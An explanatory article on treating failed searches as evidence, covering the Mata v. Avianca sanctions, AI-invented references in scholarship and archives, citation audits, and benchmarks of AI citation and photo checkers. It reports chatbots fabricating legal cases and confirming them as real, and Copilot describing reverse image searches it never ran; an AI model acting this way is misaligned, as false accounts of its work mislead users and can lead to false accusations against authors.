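Schwartz's client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. Schwartz wanted decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "like a super search engine", and it gave him several decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting filing on March 1 without reading any of the cases it cited.

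ChatGPT had invented *Varghese* and several of the other cases. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes Schwartz's testimony. When the judge asked what had happened when he looked for the full text of *Varghese*, Schwartz answered, "I couldn't find it." He described his reaction when the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."

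His reasoning was roughly this:

1. ChatGPT finds cases and cannot make them up.
2. ChatGPT gave me *Varghese*.
3. So *Varghese* exists.
4. I cannot find it, so it must be unpublished or hard to get.

The conclusions follow well enough from the first two steps, but the first premise is false. By believing it, he gave fabrication a probability of zero. Under Bayes' rule, odds of zero stay at zero however large the likelihood ratio, so no failed search could have made him doubt that the case was real while he held that belief.

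His explanations did not fit the citation either. ChatGPT had placed *Varghese* at 925 F.3d 1339, which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A decision printed there is not unpublished, and an appeal would not remove it from the volume. Schwartz knew that free websites display a reported decision when someone types in its citation. Those sites should have had nearly every case of this kind, so failing to find one was a strong warning. (At one point he testified that he thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". The judge did not believe him.)

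Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. This reply was almost no evidence that the cases were real, because a chatbot that has invented a case may confirm it as readily as a real one. In May, Schwartz presented the exchange as an assurance that had misled him, but in June he said it had confirmed his growing suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

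After failing to find several of the cases, Castel ordered LoDuca to file copies. The lawyers sent only excerpts and admitted that they could not locate one decision. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* then confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and that nobody of that name had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number and the page in the *Federal Reporter* each belonged to another case. The opinion began with a woman's claim over a man's wrongful death, then switched to a different plaintiff, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Each of these findings contradicted something in the citation or the opinion, which is stronger evidence than an empty search result alone.

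Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would merely have been unreasonable, but Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that two of the cases did not exist, and had "consciously avoided confirming that fact". His testimony left unclear whether he had searched for *Varghese* before the March filing or only before the one in April, but either way he did not disclose the result. The failed search therefore helped turn a careless mistake into bad faith. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge named as an author in the fake opinions.

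Researchers can also reason that a source they cannot find may still exist. Retraction Watch reported on a journal article about mental health after bowel surgery in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Its author said she had used AI while drafting and had kept some doubtful references to verify later, "in case some of these were real but hard to find". She said she had then submitted the wrong draft. Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, exposed the problem after a colleague asked her for two of the cited articles. They were recent, so she expected to find them easily, but when she opened the journal issues where they should have been, she found different articles.

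### Records that no library has

Librarians used to have good reason to think a missing source was merely hard to find. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University says that before ChatGPT she could be "relatively certain that it did exist somewhere" (Roth, 2026, *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*). Searches usually failed because of a mistake in the request. In the Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), librarian Rebecca Schneider recalls someone who asked for "Chicago in Black and White" but wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*.

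Schneider and a colleague could not find a 1970s article that a researcher had requested, whether in the journal, in its digital version or in any index. The citation gave a real journal, issue and date, and the supposed author was a noted legal historian. The only place that cited the article was a 300-word post on a news website, written in a style Schneider recognized from ChatGPT. Two of the post's three sources did not exist. A person who misremembers a title usually gets some of the other details wrong too, so a clean, complete citation to an article that cannot be found can be more suspicious than a muddled one.

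This problem is harder for archives. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives historians use heavily, warned about chatbots that invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. Its *Important notice* tells readers that failing to find a reference "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information". It lists other possible causes, including an incomplete citation, a document held by another institution and an AI fabrication.

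Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a Library of Virginia estimate that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of those questions cite invented sources, and the library has not published a count. Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's work with researchers, said it would ask people to check their sources first and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably limit the time its staff spend on verification.

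Gizmodo's *Librarians aren't hiding secret books from you that only AI knows about* reports Falls's impression that users do not seem to believe librarians who tell them a record does not exist. An archive that had never held a file would say it had no such record, but an archive hiding the file might say the same, so a user's suspicion depends mainly on what he already believed. If a chatbot has given him a catalogue number and he is sure it could not have made one up, concealment is one of the few explanations left. Archives do keep some files closed, which makes concealment easier to believe.

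Falls also said that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to prove the same of a published work. A published book leaves traces in many places, such as library catalogues, reviews and publishers' lists. If ten libraries each have an even chance of listing a real book, independently of one another, the chance that it is missing from all ten catalogues is about one in a thousand. A letter, however, may exist in a single copy, and an archive's inventory may describe only the box that contains it. If the inventory lists 30% of letters individually, a search for a real letter will fail 70% of the time.

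An archivist who cannot find a cited document can still check the details in the citation. A chatbot may cite a collection that the archive never had, or a reference number in a format it never used. Vergano names two invented sources, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, that are easier to rule out than a single letter. Similarly, Marcyk cannot prove that an article does not exist, but she can tell a patron where it should be and that it is not there.

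### How many references are fabricated?

Researchers who audit published papers face the same uncertainty about millions of references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers but avoided ruling on individual references. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals.

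The team first looked up each reference's title in two databases and found 95.1% of them. The remaining 4.9% came to more than five million references, but a failed search didn't prove that these were fabricated. Many pointed to websites or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had misread. After the team removed the non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, 1.54% remained unmatched. A Google Scholar search then found some of those.

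Some of the references still unmatched were real. To allow for them, the team used the years before chatbots as a baseline, since the unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022:

estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

By August 2025 this difference was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 fabricated references, assuming the trends up to August continued through December.

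This method assumes that innocent causes of unmatched references did not become more common. If authors had started citing more obscure sources, or the databases had fallen behind on new papers, some of the unmatched references behind the increase would be to real works. Zhao and colleagues have evidence that language models caused much of the increase, because the rates were higher in arXiv subfields, and in individual papers, whose wording suggested more use of AI. But the method cannot identify which references are fabricated. It can only estimate the probability that an unmatched reference is fabricated, based on how far that month's unmatched share exceeds the earlier share.

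The increase also came mostly from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of such papers rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half the references were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who checks three references and finds them all has therefore learned little about whether the others can be found.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a second large audit, which covered papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if the work was in none of four databases, including Google Scholar, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Its precision was 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was wrong. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026)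 reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026.

The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Topaz's team tried to verify 97.1 million references that carried PubMed numbers and found 4,046 fabricated ones. That is about one in 24,000, compared with about one in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central in August 2025. Topaz's figure also covers earlier years, when fabrication was rarer. The restriction to references with PubMed numbers probably matters more, because an invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so the team may never have checked many fabricated references.

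### From "not found" to "fabricated"

Smaller audits can judge references one at a time. *HalluCitation Matters* covered 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Its software checked only references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, for which good lists of papers exist. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers because their titles were not similar enough to any in the databases. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand, stopping at the first fabricated reference in each paper. They confirmed at least one fabricated reference in each of 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

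As far as the researchers could tell, nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms, often because software had misread the PDF. Papers with more flags were much more likely to contain a fabricated reference, since software rarely misreads many entries in the same list. Fabricated references were found in 5.5% of papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten of those with nine or more.

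In this audit, a careful search that found no corresponding paper was enough for a verdict. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) counted a reference as fabricated only if repeated searches found no valid record *and* they could show that some of its details were false. From 113,588 references in 5,225 computing-education papers published since 2021, they selected 464 to check by hand. Thirty references in 14 papers met both conditions.

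One of the 30 references gave the real title of a paper on training schoolteachers, but all four listed authors were wrong, and no paper in the proceedings started on the cited page. Seventeen of the references were hybrids like this one, combining a real title with invented authors or other false details. A search by title alone would have found a match for them. Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that do not exist, so their count would also miss such hybrids.

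| Papers audited | References considered | Result | What counted as fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | 111 million | About 147,000 references in 2025 | The rise in unmatched references above the old rate |
| PubMed Central, 2023 to early 2026 | 97.1 million | 4,046 references | A work in none of four databases |
| Computational linguistics, 2024–25 | 741,656, before filtering | 295 papers | A work that searches by hand did not find, or with at least two key details wrong |
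| Computing education, 2021–26 | 113,588, before filtering | 30 references in 14 papers | A failed search plus provably false details |

When a reference names a particular conference, anyone can check it against the complete list of papers from that conference. If the paper is not on the list, the reference is false. The linguistics audit mostly dealt with references of this kind, so its failed searches were strong evidence that the references were false.

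The rules differ more for a source that no list covers, such as an unpublished report. A researcher using the linguistics rule might call a real report fabricated because nobody had put it online, while an invented report could go uncounted under the computing-education rule because none of its details was provably false. Denny and colleagues accepted that they would miss some fabrications and call their count a lower bound. Their rule is better for accusing a named author, but an estimate of how common the problem is should also allow for the cases the rule misses.

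Some researchers avoid calling a reference "fabricated" just because they cannot find it. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects and found 69 (2.16%) with at least one reference that they "could not verify". They note that incomplete information or an unusual publication could explain some of these cases.

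Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes a Dutch investigation that used a language model with a search engine to look for references missing from academic databases. The model could clear a reference by finding it, but only people could label one as fabricated, after searching by hand. This protects authors who cite obscure sources, but an invented reference can still be cleared if the model finds a web page that cites it.

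### When invented references get into the index

An invented reference can trigger a real citation alert. Google Scholar alerted Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that he did not recognize the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

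Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* explains how such a reference can become a search result. Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to works it already has. When it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference, with "CITATION" in front of the title. The entry has no abstract and usually no link to the text, but it can collect citations. Tay's own blog posts have such entries. They are useful for real works that are not online, but Google Scholar can also create one for a paper that does not exist.

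An author who looks for an invented paper may find an entry with dozens of citations, assume it is real and cite it too. Tay describes one invented reference with 43 citations. When he asked a free version of ChatGPT about it, the chatbot said the paper existed and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

*HalluCitation Matters* found an invented paper about tricking chatbots into ignoring their safety rules. Google Scholar listed it as an ACL 2024 paper, although no such paper appeared there, and more than one later article cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that they could not link to any real publication but that already appeared in other papers' bibliographies. In their audit, they accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so they would have missed some fabrications that other papers had copied.

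When fabricated references gain database entries, a match weakens as evidence more than an empty result does. Suppose a search finds 95% of real references and 1% of fabricated ones. A match then favors "real" by 95 to 1, and an empty result favors "fabricated" by about 20 to 1. If the share of fabricated references with entries rises to 20%, a match favors "real" by less than 5 to 1, while an empty result still favors "fabricated" by 16 to 1.

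People cited nonexistent papers before chatbots existed. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) traced a nonexistent article with nearly 400 citations to the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. Some of the papers citing Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021, so people may have created that reference by copying or confusing real ones. AI can produce such references much faster, but an entry that predates ChatGPT does not prove that the work exists.

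Databases differ in how they handle references that match no known work. Tay believes that OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not create entries for them, although loose matching could still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. A better check is to open the work itself, or the journal issue that should contain it. Waite did this for the missing surgery articles, and her findings would have been the same however often those articles had been cited.

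### What happens to the author

In US federal courts, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The same duty applies if she later defends the document. So once the other side reports that it cannot find a case she cited, she has to find it or withdraw the citation. Judge Castel wrote that the record in *Mata* would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after the airline's brief or his orders for copies of the cases.

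Scientific publishers have started to set penalties too. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors when there is "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". The wording comes from a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section (FlowingData, 2026). Examples of such evidence include citations to nonexistent papers and leftover comments from the model (CERN Courier, 2026). ArXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can complain about any that get through.

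Denny and colleagues list other responses. The ACM, a large computing society and publisher, may retract papers over integrity problems arising from AI use. Some computing-education venues now reject submissions with fabricated references without review, and at least one journal does not let the authors resubmit the work.

An empty search result alone should rarely meet arXiv's standard. The work may still exist, and even if it doesn't, AI may not have written the reference. An author may have copied it from Google Scholar or another paper's bibliography. She should still have looked at the source, but failing to do so is different from leaving a chatbot's output unchecked. *HalluCitation Matters* argues against automatic penalties for this reason. It recommends that conferences ask for corrections when a paper has only a few such references, and give authors tools to check their reference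 lists before submission.

Innocent explanations for a missing source are common. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed to differ from those in the publisher's records. In 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, sometimes because software had mangled an accented letter. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many ways. An author may also have changed her name. *GhostCite* (2026) adds that the databases are incomplete and disagree with one another. Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that simple tools for finding fabricated references can produce false positives.

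Strict rules may also catch only a small share of cases. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts support arXiv's ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, where 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

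When a journal editor cannot find a source, asking the author for a copy, or at least the title page, seems a fairer first step than a penalty. Castel did much the same when he ordered copies filed. An author who has read an obscure pamphlet can often respond in minutes. One who consulted a letter in an archive may have no copy but can say which box it was in.

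## Do AI systems that check sources read an empty search correctly?

An editor can ask a language model to check whether a source exists. The model searches databases and gives a verdict, which depends on how it interprets a missing record. It may conclude that something does not exist because a partial list leaves it out, or it may fail to draw that conclusion even from a complete list. The first error can give false reassurance when the missing item is a warning on a drug label, or lead to a false accusation against the author who cited it when the item is a paper.

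### Identical titles, different lists

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for what a list covers. One question in its test, CROWN-QA, is whether any paper in any track of MLConf 2024, an invented conference, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. Each version of the question gives the model the same titles, none of which contains the phrase. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is no. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the right answer is "unknown", because the search may have missed the paper. The answer is also "unknown" if they come from a complete index of the main track, because the paper could have appeared in another track. Treating a missing title as proof that no such paper exists (the closed-world assumption) is therefore right only for the first list.

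The main part of the test has 2,500 pairs. The two items in a pair ask the same question and show the same facts, but only one item's source is complete for that question. In half of the pairs, the other source is partial or leaves its coverage unclear. In the rest, it is complete only for something too narrow, such as the main track. A model gets a pair right only if it answers "no" when the source is complete for the question and "unknown" when it isn't, so a model that always gives the same answer gets none right.

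Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models with a plain prompt, then with variations, one of which included the rule about complete coverage and an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the share of insufficient lists that each model treated as proof of absence. The last two columns cover only partial lists that were identified in the source by type, such as "highlights digest" instead of "master index", with no statement that anything was missing.

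| Model | All insufficient lists, plain prompt | All insufficient lists, rule and reasoning | Partial lists identified by type, plain prompt | Partial lists identified by type, rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 28% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 25% | 100% | 93% |

The rule helped a lot when the source stated its coverage, but very little when only the type of source, such as a digest, indicated it. With the plain prompt, Haiku answered "no" for 96% of the master indexes and similar complete sources, and for 87% of the digests and similar partial ones, so a "no" was only about 1.1 times as likely for a complete source as for a partial one.

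The models rarely went wrong on the complete sources, even though "the master index lists these titles" does not strictly rule out other titles. Their mistake was to read a digest as if it were an index. In another variation, they had to write down what the question covered, what the source covered and whether the source was sufficient. When the final answer was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of the source (45% to 72% of cases, depending on the model).

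Telling a model to be cautious mostly traded one error for the other. With the rule alone, Qwen wrongly answered "no" for 27% of the insufficient lists and wrongly answered "unknown" for 13% of the complete ones. When the prompt also told it to answer "unknown" if in doubt, those rates were 13% and 31%. When it had to review its first answer, the rates were 9% and 42%.

A second part of the test uses 1,599 examples built from real conference proceedings and US drug labels. With the plain prompt, Qwen treated 26% of the partial lists of real paper titles as proof of absence, Haiku 80% and Gemma 99%. Qwen's figure fell to zero when the rule was stated, but only because it answered "unknown" for every list, including the complete ones.

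The drug labels show how false reassurance could arise. One question asks whether the warnings section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". In one version, the model receives only the label's highlights, which state that they do not contain all the information needed to use the drug. Haiku treated such highlights as proof of absence 81% of the time with the plain prompt and 15% with the rule and reasoning. The other two models almost never made this mistake with the plain prompt. CROWN-QA did not include larger models, which may do better throughout.

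### When one database has no match

In a citation check, the same error produces false alarms. *HALLMARK* tests citation checkers on 2,526 bibliography entries. Some describe real papers, and the others have faults such as an invented title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. The main results come from 1,119 of the entries, 606 with faults and 513 without.

The simplest checker tested looks up the reference's DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for a paper, and applies a few rules to catch problems such as impossible dates. Most of the language models judged each reference from memory. GPT-5.1 also had a version that could make up to five database lookups per reference. The two-stage system passes a reference to a language model only if a rule-based program cannot classify it. The last two columns below are calculated from the detection and false-positive rates, and precision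 assumes that 2% of the references in a collection are bad.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 4% |
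| GPT-5.1, with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 2.0 | 4% |
| Two-stage system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 27 | 35% |

In 10,000 references at that base rate, 200 are bad and 9,800 are good. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags 95 of the bad ones and 490 of the good ones, so 95 of its 585 flags are correct, or 16%. That is the best precision of any independent checker in the test. GPT-5.1 with lookups catches 193 bad references but also flags nearly 4,700 good ones, so someone would have to check about 25 flags to find each bad reference. Two percent is a fairly high base rate, since the highest estimate in Zhao and colleagues' audit was 1.91%, for SSRN. At 0.5%, Opus 4.7's precision falls from 11% to 3%.

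The database lookups made GPT-5.1's all-clear more reliable. In the same 10,000 references, the chance that an unflagged reference is bad falls from about 0.6% without lookups to 0.13% with them. Its flags became no more informative, because detections and false alarms rose in proportion. An author who wants to be sure of her own bibliography might accept the extra work of checking more flags, but a conference checking thousands of papers probably could not.

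*HALLMARK* attributes the false alarms to how the model combined its results, since it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. This can explain only part of GPT-5.1's false alarms, because the model flagged 41.1% of good references even without lookups. The results for Sonnet 4.6 are better evidence. In runs from May 2026, it wrongly flagged 12.7% of good references from memory, but 43.1% when it could call a lookup program.

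All these rates depend on the test conditions. Rewording the prompt could change a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the models' ranking stayed much the same. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of good references in May and 15.4% in September, with the same prompt and settings. A conference that wants to know how often its checker raises false alarms should therefore run its own test on references known to be good, and repeat it from time to time.

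### Combining several empty lookups

A checker that searches several databases needs a rule for when they disagree. If it flags a reference that *any* database lacks, a real reference passes only if every database has it, so adding a database never reduces false alarms and usually increases them. If it flags a reference only when *all* the databases lack it, adding a database never increases false alarms. For example, suppose three databases each hold 90% of real papers and their gaps are independent. The chance of flagging a real paper is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, under the first rule and 0.1³, or 0.1%, under the second.

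*HALLMARK* compared such rules on the same lookups in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. A title counted as found if it was at least 85% similar to one in the database.

| Flag the reference if | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any database lacks it | 83.5% | 72.9% | 1.1 |
| Fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 2.1 |
| All three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 5.1 |

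Nearly three quarters of the good references were missing from at least one database, so an empty result from a single database was almost no evidence that a reference was bad. The strictest rule reduced false alarms by a factor of 15, but it missed three quarters of the bad references. Many of the ones it missed gave a real paper's title with the wrong authors or conference, so a title search still found the paper.

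*HALLMARK* proposes a remedy for both problems. A checker should flag a reference if none of the sources has the work, or if the record it finds contradicts the reference. When only some of the sources lack the work, it should mark the case as uncertain and leave the decision to a person. The rule-based program bibtex-updater works this way. When its undecided cases were counted as good, it caught 82.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the good ones.

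The two-stage system runs this program first. The program settled 882 of the 1,119 references and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which labeled 151 bad and two good and left 84 undecided. The result in the table counts those 84 as bad, so flagging all 237 as bad without using Sonnet would have changed only two verdicts. The first stage therefore accounts for nearly all of the system's result.

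That matters because the program's developers also built the benchmark and designed the two together. Some of the faults in the test are ones the program checks for. *HALLMARK* therefore leaves the program and the two-stage systems out of its ranking and treats their scores as an upper bound. The comparison also depends on what counts as a bad reference. If flagging a real work cited with wrong details counts as a false accusation, the program does better alone than as part of the two-stage system.

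A further test used 341 journal references that ChatGPT had produced for an earlier study, 169 of them bad. The program caught 92.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the good ones, which suggests that the shared design does not fully explain its success. The program caught all 139 invented works but only three of the 12 references with the wrong authors.

GPT-5.1 with access to the program wrongly flagged 4.5% of the good journal references, compared with 47.0% in the main test. Databases cover these journal articles well, so the model got few of the unclear results that led to false alarms on conference papers. A model that misreads gaps in database coverage may therefore look reliable when tested in a field with few gaps, and then do badly on regional journals or workshop papers.

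Agreement among databases doesn't help if they all received the wrong query. Most of the five checkers that Badalova and Mayr compared consult several databases, yet even the best one's flags were barely more informative than GPT-5.1's. Badalova and Mayr blame gaps in the databases, incomplete records, access limits and errors in extracting references from PDFs.

If software runs two titles together, no database will contain the combined title, and the strictest rule will flag a real paper. *HALLMARK* supplied its references as clean, structured records, so its results don't cover this error. A person checking a flag should first compare the title that the software searched for with the one printed in the paper.

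### Papers newer than the model

A language model that checks references from memory is also searching a collection, and its coverage is worse for papers published near or after the end of its training data. *HALLMARK* compared false-positive rates on papers from 2021 to 2023 with those on 300 papers from 2024 and 2025.

| Model, from memory | Good references flagged, 2021–23 | Good references flagged, 2024–25 |
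|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the models treated unfamiliar papers as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the independent checkers, but at a 2% base rate its precision fell from 16% to 5% on the newer papers. These false alarms would mostly affect authors who cite the latest work.

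The two Claude models did well, but they have some of the latest training data in the group and may have seen the papers, so the test cannot show that they handle unfamiliar work better. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, but it still flagged 41.3% of the good papers from 2024 and 2025, so recent data alone was not enough for it to do well. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

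Database lookups are less helpful for very recent papers because Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add new preprints. Such a paper may be missing from both the databases and the model's memory.

*HALLMARK* also tried adding a note to the prompt that reminded the model of its cutoff and told it to answer "uncertain" if it could not recall a paper with confidence. GPT-5.1 then made no false accusations on the newer papers, but it answered "uncertain" for 94% of those references and for 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the newer references and 9% of the older ones, and its false-positive rate on the newer papers fell from 18.6% to 9.7%. (It had started higher than in the table because this was a later run.)

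### Photographs, failed searches and searches that never ran

Chatbots that check photographs make similar mistakes. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten published pictures by professional photojournalists. It asked them whether each picture was real and who took it, where and when. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one real picture AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

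GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that a "thorough reverse search" had not found it at any major news outlet or agency, and that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real. This is Goldberg's argument from silence. The point about the press is reasonable, but the search was the weak step, because news media had published the picture.

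Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for that description, rather than comparing images. One of them confused a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco with a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, because "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. A text search can easily miss a picture that many newspapers have printed, so finding nothing is very weak evidence that the picture is fake. GPT-5 seemed to run a real reverse image search, but only some of the time.

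A chatbot may also report a search it never made. When asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot listed searches on Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex that it had not run. It also cited camera data that the uploaded screenshot did not contain, and concluded that the picture showed St Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. If a chatbot says it searched and found no match, the user should ask for the search results or run the search herself.

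A search can also fail after it starts. During the *HALLMARK* tests, Semantic Scholar rejected the software's access key, and OpenAlex began to require a key in early 2026, which stopped programs that had been querying it without one. If a checker records these failures as "no record found", it will accuse authors because a database was unavailable.

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent of the same name that checks whether the situation shown in a picture is real. Its instructions define tool errors and blocked access as "limitations, not observations that support either verdict". A search that runs properly and finds nothing counts as an observation about that query, but cannot by itself prove a picture fake. The software keeps failed requests and empty results in its history with their original status, so the final step can tell them apart.

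A stricter rule applies when a model reviews examples for training the agent. An empty search may then add to other evidence only if it covered a named, authoritative source or a limited collection. For example, a museum's own schedule could help refute a poster for an exhibition that it does not list, but a general web search that finds no trace of the exhibition could not settle whether it is real. This rule applies the distinction that CROWN-QA tests.

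The agent's test set has 377 pictures of real situations and 1,150 of false ones. A generated picture can count as real if what it shows is true. With GPT-5.5, the agent rejected 72% of the false pictures and 16% of the real ones, and with Gemini 3.7 Flash, 79% and 16%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same instructions, it rejected 95% of the false pictures but also 70% of the real ones. It was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to reject a false picture as a real one, compared with 4.5 times for GPT-5.5 and 5.0 times for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

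Wang and colleagues did not run the agent without these rules, so the rules' effect is unknown. Before training, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 93% of the false pictures and 49% of the real ones. After training on reviewed investigations and corrected decisions, it rejected 78% of the false pictures and 20% of the real ones, which doubled the likelihood ratio of a rejection from 1.9 to 3.9.

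## Which checks on AI outputs take "not seen before" as a good sign?

Companies and researchers also run copy checks on what AI systems produce, and three of these checks treat an empty result as good news. The maker of a coding assistant may block suggestions that match public code and assume that the rest owe nothing to anyone. A laboratory may search its training data for the questions of an exam, find none and conclude that its model worked out the answers. A mathematician may search the literature for a chatbot's proof, find nothing and conclude that the chatbot discovered it. All three conclusions can be wrong even if the check ran properly. (The same is true of lists of known harmful files or images, since a missing entry doesn't show that an item is harmless.)

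### Filters that block exact copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may include private details or copyrighted prose. The simplest safeguard compares the output with the training data and blocks any long match. By 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with existing code. An output can pass such a filter and still be a copy if the model did not copy word for word.

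Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption with their own, stricter filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each new token, the filter checks whether it would complete a ten-token run on a list taken from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. The list held only runs that occurred at least ten times, because models mostly memorize repeated text. This restriction cut the list from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes.

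The filter made the output less similar to the training text, but a reader would still call some of it a copy. The model would change a spelling, a space or a punctuation mark, then return to the original wording until the filter intervened again.

They also measured how many near-copies models produce without a filter. They counted a passage as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. Including near-copies as well as exact copies doubled the number of memorized passages in the worst case. They warn that the cutoff is rough, and that a person might not consider every passage above it a copy.

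In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 50 tokens of a training passage and calculated how likely the models were to produce the next 50. Models usually pick each token at random from the most likely candidates, so one opening can lead to many continuations. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B's most likely continuation was not an exact match, so an exact-match check on that output would have found nothing. But the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact text, and at least a 72% chance of producing text within five small edits of it.

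The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(continuation) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

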